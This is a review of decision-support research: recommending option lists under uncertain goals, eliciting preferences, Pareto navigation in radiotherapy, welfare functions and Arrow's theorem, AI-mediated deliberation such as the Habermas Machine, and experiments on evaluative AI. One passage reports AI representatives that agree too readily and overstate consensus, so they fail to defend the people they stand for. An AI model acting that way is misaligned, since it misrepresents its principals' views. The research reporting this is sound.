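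### When nobody knows how common each goal is

The designer of a new service may not know how common each goal is. Viappiani and Boutilier use minimax regret for this case. A list's regret for a given goal is the value of the best option overall minus the value of the best option on the list. The designer finds each list's largest regret across all goals, then picks the list for which it is smallest.

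In one example, there are five options scored on two criteria, and the user's weights could be anything. The safest single recommendation scores 0.5 on one criterion and 0.3 on the other. Some other option is better whatever the weights, but this one is never more than 0.5 worse than the best option, while every other option can be. If the system can show two options, the safest pair leaves this one out and reduces the worst possible loss to 0.07.

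Minimax regret and EUS can favour very different options when some goals are rare. This happens if we add an option D to the earlier example, along with a third kind of user, one in twenty, who values D at 10 and everything else at 0. The other users have no use for D. A and B are still the pair with the highest EUS, worth 9.5 on average, but they give the third kind of user nothing. The pair with the smallest worst-case regret is C and D, with which nobody loses more than 4 and the average falls to 6.2. Choosing between these pairs means deciding how much most users should give up for a few, which can't be settled by calculation. However, the conflict is avoidable if there is room for a third option, because showing A, B and D gives everyone their favourite.

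The theorem also holds for regret, so the list with the smallest worst-case loss is again the best question. This version handles mistakes poorly because each answer permanently rules out every goal inconsistent with it, and a single mistaken answer can rule out the person's actual goal.

### Asking people what they want

All of these methods work better when the system knows more about the user. The most direct approach is to ask users how much weight they give each criterion, as some of the knee decision aids do. Ceyhan notes that people find weights hard to interpret because their effect depends on each criterion's units and range. A weight of one half on cost means something different when plans cost between €5,000 and €6,000 than when they cost up to €100,000.

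Weights can also make some compromises unreachable. Suppose A scores 10 and 0 on two criteria, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. None dominates another, but with any weights that add up to 1, either A or B scores at least 5 and C scores 4, so C never ranks first. Someone who needs at least 3 on both criteria wants C but will never find it by adjusting the weights. A system that asks for targets instead ("at least 3 on each") can reach any option in the Pareto set.

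People usually find it easier to choose between concrete options than to give numbers. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies this to people who want to overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. Most software for this assumes that a given step is equally hard for everyone, and might tell someone with heavy medical bills to cut their monthly spending. The paper's program shows the person two to four plans, asks which they would rather follow, and updates its estimate of how hard each step is for them. It chooses the set of plans with the highest expected utility of selection, which measures how good the person's preferred plan from the set is likely to be for them. On synthetic and real-world datasets, a handful of questions produced plans that required up to 50% less effort from the user than those from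 methods that ignore individual differences.

People who like none of the options can still say how they should differ. The recommender in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asks whether the user would like something funnier or less funny than the films shown. Funniness has no official measure, so the system estimates it from viewers' tags and gives less weight to answers about words that viewers use inconsistently. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a similar exchange for choosing a route. The traveller says which objective should improve, and the software looks for an undominated route that is certain to be better on that objective.

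Recent systems question people in ordinary language. *BED-LLM* (2025) has a language model choose the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, another model rated the resulting recommendations more highly than those from simply prompting a model to ask questions. *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions in a similar way and stops when the best remaining question would add little compared with the first, so some people answer fewer questions than others. However, information about a person doesn't always help with their decision. Learning that a patient loves gardening may teach a system a lot about her without changing which treatment suits her. Viappiani and Boutilier's measure gives such a question no value because it counts only improvements in the recommendation. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*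 (2026) uses a simulation to study how a model's own tendencies can also influence what it asks about.

ParetoChat translates requests into settings for a conventional optimiser, so the language model never invents the options. In tests with a simulated decision maker, it needed to generate fewer options than established methods but gave less consistent results. One published conversation shows how a translation can narrow a choice. After seeing a balanced delivery plan, the user asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat offered 34 minutes for €25,000 and explained that it had looked for a time "as close as possible" to the target. A 30-minute plan existed, at €100,000. Ceyhan counts this as a success because the user had earlier asked for balance. But the user could not have known that the faster plan existed, and could reasonably have concluded that 34 minutes was the fastest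 available.

Ceyhan found translation errors in a trial on real courier data too, and recommends showing users the settings so that they can correct them. That would help with a misread request, but not with a missing criterion, because ParetoChat does not let users add one. The method in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) learns how people like their screens arranged, but it too can estimate preferences only for objectives its designers put in the model.

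### When the question changes the answer

These methods treat the user's goals as fixed before the first question, but behavioural economists have found that people often form their preferences while deciding. Viappiani and Boutilier accept this and consider helping people construct preferences an important job for a recommender. They argue that a system still needs to discover those preferences, whether people had them beforehand or formed them while deciding.

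The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a designer choose the first list. Suppose a customer hasn't yet thought about whether speed or battery life matters more to her. The list with the highest EUS contains the two extreme laptops. She picks the one with the long battery life, and the system infers that she cares about battery life and bases every later list on that. If she had first seen the two middling laptops, she might have decided that she wanted some of both. In Chang's terms, each list gives her different features to commit to. The calculation behind the theorem treats her pick as evidence of a goal she already had, but the list may have helped create that goal.

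Designers can test whether the first options shown affect the goals a system ends up inferring. To do this, they can randomly assign users to different opening lists and compare the inferred goals between groups. The system can also show users what it has inferred about them and let them revise it. Both steps make the influence easier to notice, but neither removes it, since people have to see some options first.

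### Doctors moving along the Pareto set themselves

Another approach is to let people explore the trade-offs directly, as radiotherapy planners already do. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Planning software computes a sample of plans in which no aim can be improved without worsening another, and gives each aim a slider. Moving a slider blends these precomputed plans and immediately redraws the dose, so the user can see how much improving one aim affects the others.

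Specialist planners normally operate the sliders, and a doctor approves the result. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (2017), Müller, Shih and colleagues had doctors operate the sliders themselves for 12 brain-tumour patients and 10 prostate patients they had already treated. The doctors could not see the plans those patients had received. Prostate cases took an average of 10 minutes with about nine sliders, and brain-tumour cases took 16 minutes with about 15.

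The doctors' plans were about as good as the planners', but the doctors set different priorities. For the prostate patients, they protected the bladder and rectum more and accepted weaker coverage of the safety margin around the target. For the brain tumours, they allowed a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. They also said they understood the trade-offs better after working through them.

Two weeks later, the doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They preferred the planner's version for 12 patients and their own for five, and had no preference for the other five. The difference was not statistically significant, and 13 of the 17 preferences were slight. A second doctor, who had not taken part in the planning, preferred the doctors' prostate plans by five to three. So the study provides no evidence that people who move along a Pareto set themselves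 end up with an option they like better. The results also fit the worry about constructed preferences, since the priorities the doctors set with the sliders did not reliably seem right to them two weeks later.

*A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, which concerns cancers at the back of the nose, reports that the results of navigation vary appreciably with the doctor's experience and that newcomers find the choice demanding. A patient would presumably find 15 sliders even harder. But the patient lives with the result, and how much bladder damage to risk for better coverage of the target depends partly on what that patient values. In a survey by van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024), reported in *Bridging the care gap*, 88.3% of radiotherapy patients wanted to share in decisions about their treatment, and 23.1% said they had not experienced any choice at their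 intake appointment.

Automation can give patients even less influence over how the sliders are set. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* describes a system in which clinicians use the sliders in advance to set their hospital's preferred trade-offs for prostate cancer. The software then produces one plan for each patient. This saves the work of navigating the trade-offs in every case, but two patients with the same anatomy and opposite priorities would get the same plan.

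## When one decision must serve many people

The hospital that set one trade-off for all its prostate patients could have planned each patient's treatment separately, but a town has only one budget, and a kidney waiting list needs one rule for who goes first. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States allocated kidneys in the early 2000s by time on the list and the years of life a transplant would add. Some people objected that this was unfair to the elderly, and others that it ignored medical urgency. No software could have given each patient the rule they preferred, but in such cases it can preserve the members' power to understand the possible rules, choose one together and change it later.

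### Three policies and three ways to compare them

A social welfare function combines a policy's scores for each person or group into one number, so that a decision maker can rank policies. Suppose a council is choosing among three policies that affect two groups of equal size.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
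| Z | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

None of the policies dominates another, so removing dominated options doesn't help. The sum is highest for X, the product for Z and the minimum for Y. Under the sum, a point is worth the same whoever receives it. The product depends on proportional changes, and moving from X to Z costs the first group 30% of its score but triples the second group's. The minimum depends only on whoever is worst off. (Heitzig and Potham have to make the same choice when they add up power across a population.)

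All three rules belong to one family, the generalised *p*-means. For *N* groups with positive scores *x*,

*f*(*p*) = ((1/*N*) Σ *x*^*p*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the average, which ranks policies the same way the sum does. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the *N*th root of the product, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In the example, X is best when *p* is above about 0.73, Y is best when it is below about −1.6, and Z is best in between. Hardly anyone has an opinion on whether *p* should be 0.7 or 0.8, but that choice determines whether the first group gets 7 or 10.

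The scores also have to mean the same thing for both groups. If the second group exaggerates by multiplying all its scores by ten, its favourite, Y, has the highest sum. But X, the policy it likes least, has the highest minimum. Z still has the highest product, because every policy's product is multiplied by ten.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A council could avoid comparing scores by asking people only to rank the policies. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking must put A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they put a third option. And there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

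The Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, fails the condition about third options. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule with two voters, one who ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another who ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. With two points for first place and one for second, *b* beats *a* by 3 to 2. But if *c*, which neither voter put first, is removed, *a* and *b* tie. Whoever chooses the options can therefore affect the result without changing anyone's vote.

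The theorem has limits. Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two options, and it also gives a consistent ranking (ties aside) if people's views line up along a single scale, as they might over the size of a budget. The theorem does not apply to social welfare functions, because they use how much each group gains as well as the order of its preferences, but they need scores that are comparable across groups. A designer who collects only rankings of three or more options, and allows for every possible disagreement, has to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

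### A short list of policies

A system can show decision makers the results of using many different welfare functions instead of choosing one for them. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small set of policies called a portfolio. For every value of *p* from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves at least a fraction α of the best attainable welfare. If α is 0.9, anyone whose view of fairness matches one of these values of *p* can find a policy in the portfolio that achieves at least 90% of the best welfare attainable by their own measure.

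The algorithm starts at *p* = −ln *N* / ln(1/α) and adds the best policy there to the portfolio. This *p* is low enough that the policy is also good enough for every lower *p*, including the minimum. The algorithm then looks for a higher *p* up to which the policy is sure to remain good enough, by repeatedly halving the search range. It adds the best policy at that new *p* and repeats the process until *p* reaches 1. The search can skip whole ranges because a policy's *p*-mean never falls as *p* rises. If the policy's score at the bottom of a range is at least α times the best possible score at the top, the policy must be good enough throughout the range.

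For the council's three policies with α at 0.75, the search starts at *p* = −2.4, where Y is best. At about *p* = 0.15 it adds Z, which is good enough from there to *p* = 1. For every *p*, the better policy in this portfolio of Y and Z reaches at least 91% of the best attainable welfare, above the 75% target. The worst case is the sum (*p* = 1), where Z scores 10 and X scores 11.

However, the list no longer includes X, the first group's favourite. A portfolio can nearly cover every welfare function and still leave out the policy that some people want most. Leaving it out is defensible if the members have agreed to judge policies by overall welfare, but councillors who see only Y and Z won't learn that the first group could have had a score of 10. A system could easily show each group's best attainable score beside the portfolio.

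Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This limit holds because each time the search moves on before reaching the end, the best attainable welfare has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α, and it can't rise by more than a factor of κ over the whole range. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, so the same limit applies whether a policy affects ten groups or a thousand. It does grow with precision, and raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times larger.

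Kim and colleagues ran one of their tests on data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone and has health workers call a limited number of them each week. A single policy for choosing whom to call achieved at least 92% of the best welfare for every *p* they checked. Two policies achieved 98%, and seven achieved practically all of it, while seven picked at random achieved only 67%. Finding the seven took 69 optimisations. A faster method without a guarantee took seven optimisations and achieved 99%. In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of eight policies achieved 87%, below the target of 90%, which they attributed to randomness in training. All their tests were computational, so they don't show whether health workers would understand a portfolio or choose well from it.

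*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the welfare function directly. A health worker writes a request, such as giving priority to older people and people on low incomes, and a language model drafts many possible scoring rules. A separate program scores each draft on each part of the request, and the chosen welfare function determines which rule is used. When the researchers had an earlier system's language model make the selection, it sometimes picked a dominated rule or strongly favoured one of the two groups. In one case, a request to help people on low incomes also reduced the benefit to highly educated people, which the worker had not asked for and might never have noticed.

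### Models that vote for people

People affected by a decision can also supply the priorities themselves. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of recipients were getting 70% of donations. Sending food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, so staff, recipients, volunteers and donors had different stakes in how donations were allocated.

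Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave to travel time, poverty, the date of the last donation and other factors. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the learned models, and ten preferred the learned models. When a donation comes in, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top 12, with each stakeholder group's average ranking beside them, and makes the final decision.

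The participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The charity had only three staff, so each had about 15% of the vote, compared with about 3% for each volunteer.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets everything, was 68 under the staff's decisions, 42 under the model and 32 under random allocation. The model also chose recipients in poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation couldn't show whether volunteers would have signed up for the new trips.

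The models had some of the same problems as asking individuals what they want. One staff member's learned model emphasised travel time, while the rule she wrote favoured poorer areas. She kept the learned model because she thought it was more realistic, but a system that used only one method would have missed one of her two sets of priorities. The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations had to speak for them.

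Newer projects use language models as representatives. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) extends this work to AI safety. But a representative that agrees too readily fails to defend the views of the person it represents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives reason for caution. It compared language-model groups with the human groups they were meant to stand in for. The human groups ended in full agreement between 24% and 57% of the time, depending partly on how the researchers counted members who never posted. The task was a logic puzzle with a right answer, so the gap between model and human groups could be larger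 or smaller when people disagree about values.

### The Habermas Machine

Voting needs a list of options, and a group may not have one yet. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built largely at Google DeepMind that drafts statements a group might endorse. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree.

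In a group of about five, each person writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Unlike simple counting, the rule is designed so that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the language model writes revised versions for another vote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that the method uses rankings because strength of feeling is hard to compare between people, and people could gain influence by exaggerating it.

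In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and they wrote only one statement, with no round of criticism.

Other groups went through the full procedure with the machine, and agreement rose. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups whose human mediator beat the machine also converged, so Tessler and colleagues suggest that mediation may be responsible, whoever does it. Results were similar in their online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support there for reducing the number of people in prison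 rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) supports but complicates the general finding that language models can lead people to a proposal they accept. All three models it tested produced agreement. ChatGPT 4.0 did so with proposals close to people's original views, whereas Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba tended to lead people to accept proposals further from their starting views, after four or five rounds. The rate of agreement doesn't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons or got tired of objecting.

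### Does mediation hide disagreement?

Critics argue that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them, including Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already contains a view of what deliberation is for. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) holds that a real conflict of values should stay visible, because people who disagree about which facts matter can't resolve the conflict by looking at more facts. If half a town wants a library and the other half wants lower taxes, a statement that "we all want a thriving community" would probably win wide support without helping the councillors decide.

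In their 2026 reply, Tessler and colleagues say that common ground can include an agreed account of the disagreement, in the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject and that feed into a later vote or negotiation. This answers part of the objection, but they trained the machine to produce statements that people endorse and did not specifically reward it for spelling out a conflict. They concede that training for endorsement might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

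Agreement can also rest on a shared mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine assumes participants are already informed and does not inform them. The online assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. A group that misunderstands what a policy would cost could enthusiastically endorse a statement without making an informed choice.

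Tessler and colleagues measured whether the machine favours majorities. They converted the opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and estimated how much weight each side had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticism round gave them more than a proportional share.

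People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Participants who had seen a larger share of majority-leaning statements were no more likely to shift that way, which is evidence against mere exposure as the cause. This doesn't establish that they shifted because the majority had better arguments.

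Ordinary language models represent minority views less well than majority views when they summarise large consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented the views of people who said theirs differed less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups of opinions showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002. The differences are small but probably real, given that the best and worst models were less than 0.1 apart in overall quality. The scores came from a trained model whose judgements correlated only moderately with people's,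 at about 0.48.

The two sets of results are compatible because the Habermas Machine simulates a vote for every member and then lets the members object, while an ordinary summary does neither. The machine's results also come from groups of no more than five. To reach a thousand people, the 2026 paper suggests splitting them into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. A view held by one person in ten would have only one supporter at a typical table, and would have to be preserved through three rounds of compromise. Tessler and colleagues say the scheme needs testing.

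Another option is to publish more than one statement. Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice, which produces a slate of statements that represents each body of opinion in proportion to its size. Pol.is, an online platform, groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and shows where the groups disagree. Both methods show the disagreement, but a town that uses them must still choose one budget.

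### What a dissenting member can still do

Speaking up is hard for someone outnumbered by more powerful people. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two kinds of help with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI posted its own counterarguments, and the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. In others, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted among its own points. These juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which describes the same two designs, adds that juniors felt less ownership of the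 reworded messages. The evidence comes from just 24 juniors, but it suggests that an AI helps a dissenter more by making disagreement normal than by speaking for them.

Once the group has decided, a member who lost can leave, contest the decision or try to change it at the next vote. A volunteer driver who dislikes the food charity's rule can realistically leave, but a patient who needs a kidney has no other list to join. The less able people are to leave, the more they need ways to contest or change the decision.

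To contest a decision, people need to know how the group reached it. One volunteer in the food project saw from the published models that the charity's staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. She hoped staff would see the difference in the rankings and reconsider. If the project had shown only a single combined score, neither she nor the staff would have seen that they disagreed.

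Voting again is easy when software holds the votes. Thirteen participants in the food project answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models, and a charity could let people do so every year. But a volunteer with 3% of the vote will rarely change a result by retraining a model and may need to challenge how votes are weighted, so the group must be able to reconsider the voting rule as well as the individual votes. When votes are repeated, members may also learn to misstate their opinions to sway the result. The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine acknowledges this risk and calls for research on how to detect or discourage it.

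The objections to the American kidney rule eventually succeeded, but the process took 20 years. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

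## Experiments on how options are presented

Software can present the same options by naming the best one, setting out the evidence for and against each, or removing the weak ones and letting the person pick from the rest. Researchers have compared these designs in experiments, mostly with members of the public who made quick decisions for small payments. How options are presented often changes how people reach a decision, but it improves the decision less reliably.

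### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes evaluative AI, which is decision support that gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none. He explains the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. Most decision-support software works like Bluster, whereas evaluative AI would work like Prudence.

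Miller's proposal is meant to correct both over-reliance, where people accept software's wrong recommendations, and under-reliance, where they reject its right ones. He cites experiments in which most people paid little attention to explanations that designers hoped would help them tell good recommendations from bad, and some in which explanations made over-reliance worse. He traces poor decisions of both kinds to fixation, or settling on one hypothesis and looking only for evidence that supports it.

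In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. Miller therefore wants software to supply evidence both for and against whatever the user is considering.

His example is a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then select another diagnosis to see the evidence for and against it.

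Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He concedes that users might ignore the evidence just as they ignored explanations, and that the extra effort may put them off. He also compares evaluative AI with six criteria for good decision support and finds that it meets five. It does not help users work out how much each outcome matters to the people it affects. A knee patient could get excellent evidence about surgery from such a system but no help deciding how much she minds the risk, though the system would at least leave that decision to her.

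### Evidence on request

Early tests of the idea had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features of each house. People who got evidence about each possible answer made better decisions than people who got recommendations, and took no longer. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

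*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four strangers, such as their age, whether they worked part-time and whether they smoked. They then estimated the probability that each stranger earned more than the median income. Kornowicz graded the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

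| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst Brier score, although the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. People with access to evidence took longer than people with no AI, by more than chance would explain. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. So people may have relied on the software for some of their thinking, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

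Differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. Kornowicz's model scored 0.178, not much better than people working alone, so people had little to learn from it. The house-price study also showed participants some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz hid all of it behind buttons.

The kind of evidence may matter too. Kornowicz's program listed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the model's estimate. Adding up these effects would only reproduce that estimate, which the recommendation group got immediately. This evidence describes the model, but a patient choosing a treatment needs evidence about the treatments.

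### A bias that accuracy does not reveal

Two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions but different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026) tested for this effect in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a study of 290 people in the UK. Each person judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The sets included words that seemed to fit a theme but did not. People in four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

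One group worked without AI. Another could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation, as in evaluative AI. The other three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation, which came on its own for one group, with an explanation for another, and with tools for exploring other interpretations for the third. Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it.

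Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is how often someone says yes when the theme is there, and the false alarm rate *F* is how often they say yes when it isn't. A function *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *Z*(50%) = 0, *Z*(84%) is about 1 and *Z*(16%) is about −1. The two measures are then

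*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who says yes equally often whether or not the theme is there, and rises as they get better at telling the difference. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they need before saying yes, and is positive for cautious people and negative for those who say yes easily.

Suppose one person spots 93% of the real themes but also accepts 31% of the false ones, while another spots 69% and accepts 7%. Both have a *d′* of 2, and if half the puzzles contain a real theme, both are right 81% of the time. But the first person, with a *c* of −0.5, mostly errs by accepting false themes, while the second, with a *c* of +0.5, mostly errs by missing real ones. Recording only accuracy would hide this difference.

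Benk and Miller found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity. The criterion did differ:

| Group | Change in *c* compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that got recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, and explanations seem to have strengthened the effect. People who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion (the evidence they needed to say yes) between the practice and test puzzles, while the group without AI and the group that only explored did not. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but the same criterion as everyone else, so their knowledge did not prevent the shift. Exploring took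 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

The evidence that exploration avoids the shift is weaker than the evidence that recommendations cause it. The group that explored differed from the recommendation group by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were about the same size, this gap could easily be due to chance.

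Calling the recommendations' effect "bias" is also debatable. People were very cautious at baseline (*c* = 1.16), missing real themes far more often than they accepted false ones. A shift of −0.34 brings the two error rates closer together. Benk and Miller are thinking of a forensic analyst searching for suspects, for whom a lower criterion means more false accusations. In screening for a treatable cancer, many people would gladly accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases.

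So the right criterion depends on which mistake a person minds more, which is a question of values. Two patients who understand a test equally well could reasonably want different thresholds for acting on it. If software moves both towards the same threshold, it has changed how they weigh the two mistakes, and neither is likely to notice. Researchers could use *c* to detect this. In the word puzzles, though, nobody had a personal reason to prefer one mistake to the other, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the software moved people away from a threshold they wanted.

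### Help for doctors in a hurry

Evaluative AI takes time to use, which doctors treating a badly injured child don't have. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trained staff 12 simulated cases. For each case, participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to decide, no later than 30 seconds after it ended, whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other life-saving treatment. In some cases, a screen collected the important findings during the report. In others, it also showed recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

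The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two designs was also not significant, so these results don't show that recommendations work and information does not.

The timing is another reason to doubt the apparent benefit of recommendations. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the doctor had answered and moved on before it appeared. Doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions. While the report was still playing, the answers they settled on were right 64% of the time in cases with a recommendation and 55% in cases with information alone, even though the screens were the same up to that point. The few switches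 can explain only part of the apparent benefit, so some of it probably came from something else, such as easier cases or luck.

Twelve of the 35 said they ignored the recommendations. One surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data" and asked whose recommendations the AI had learned from. Others worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or get into legal trouble if they departed from its advice, as with NarxCare. These worries would make a recommendation harder to refuse in a real hospital than in a simulation.

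### Feedback on a person's own plan

An assistant can also help by commenting on a plan the user has written. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with direct recommendations. ExtendAI asked users to explain their plan and inserted its feedback into their text, while RecommendAI suggested what to buy. All 21 participants used both assistants to invest imaginary money in a choice of 31 funds.

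People spent about 17 minutes on the task and looked at 20 funds with ExtendAI, compared with about nine minutes and 13 funds with RecommendAI. With ExtendAI, 23% of their trades were not in their original plan, while 45% of their trades with RecommendAI were ones it had suggested. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because some people would have made the suggested trades anyway. But they fit one participant's remark that he had followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it".

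More people were confident in their decisions with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI (86% against 67%), but fewer were satisfied once they saw the results (43% against 67%). Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some liked having to think, while others complained that ExtendAI was too tied to their own ideas to offer anything new. One participant admitted that he looked through its feedback for sentences that confirmed his strategy. The study was so small that Reicherts and colleagues reported only descriptive statistics. The nearly even split in preferences is therefore more informative than the small differences in ratings.

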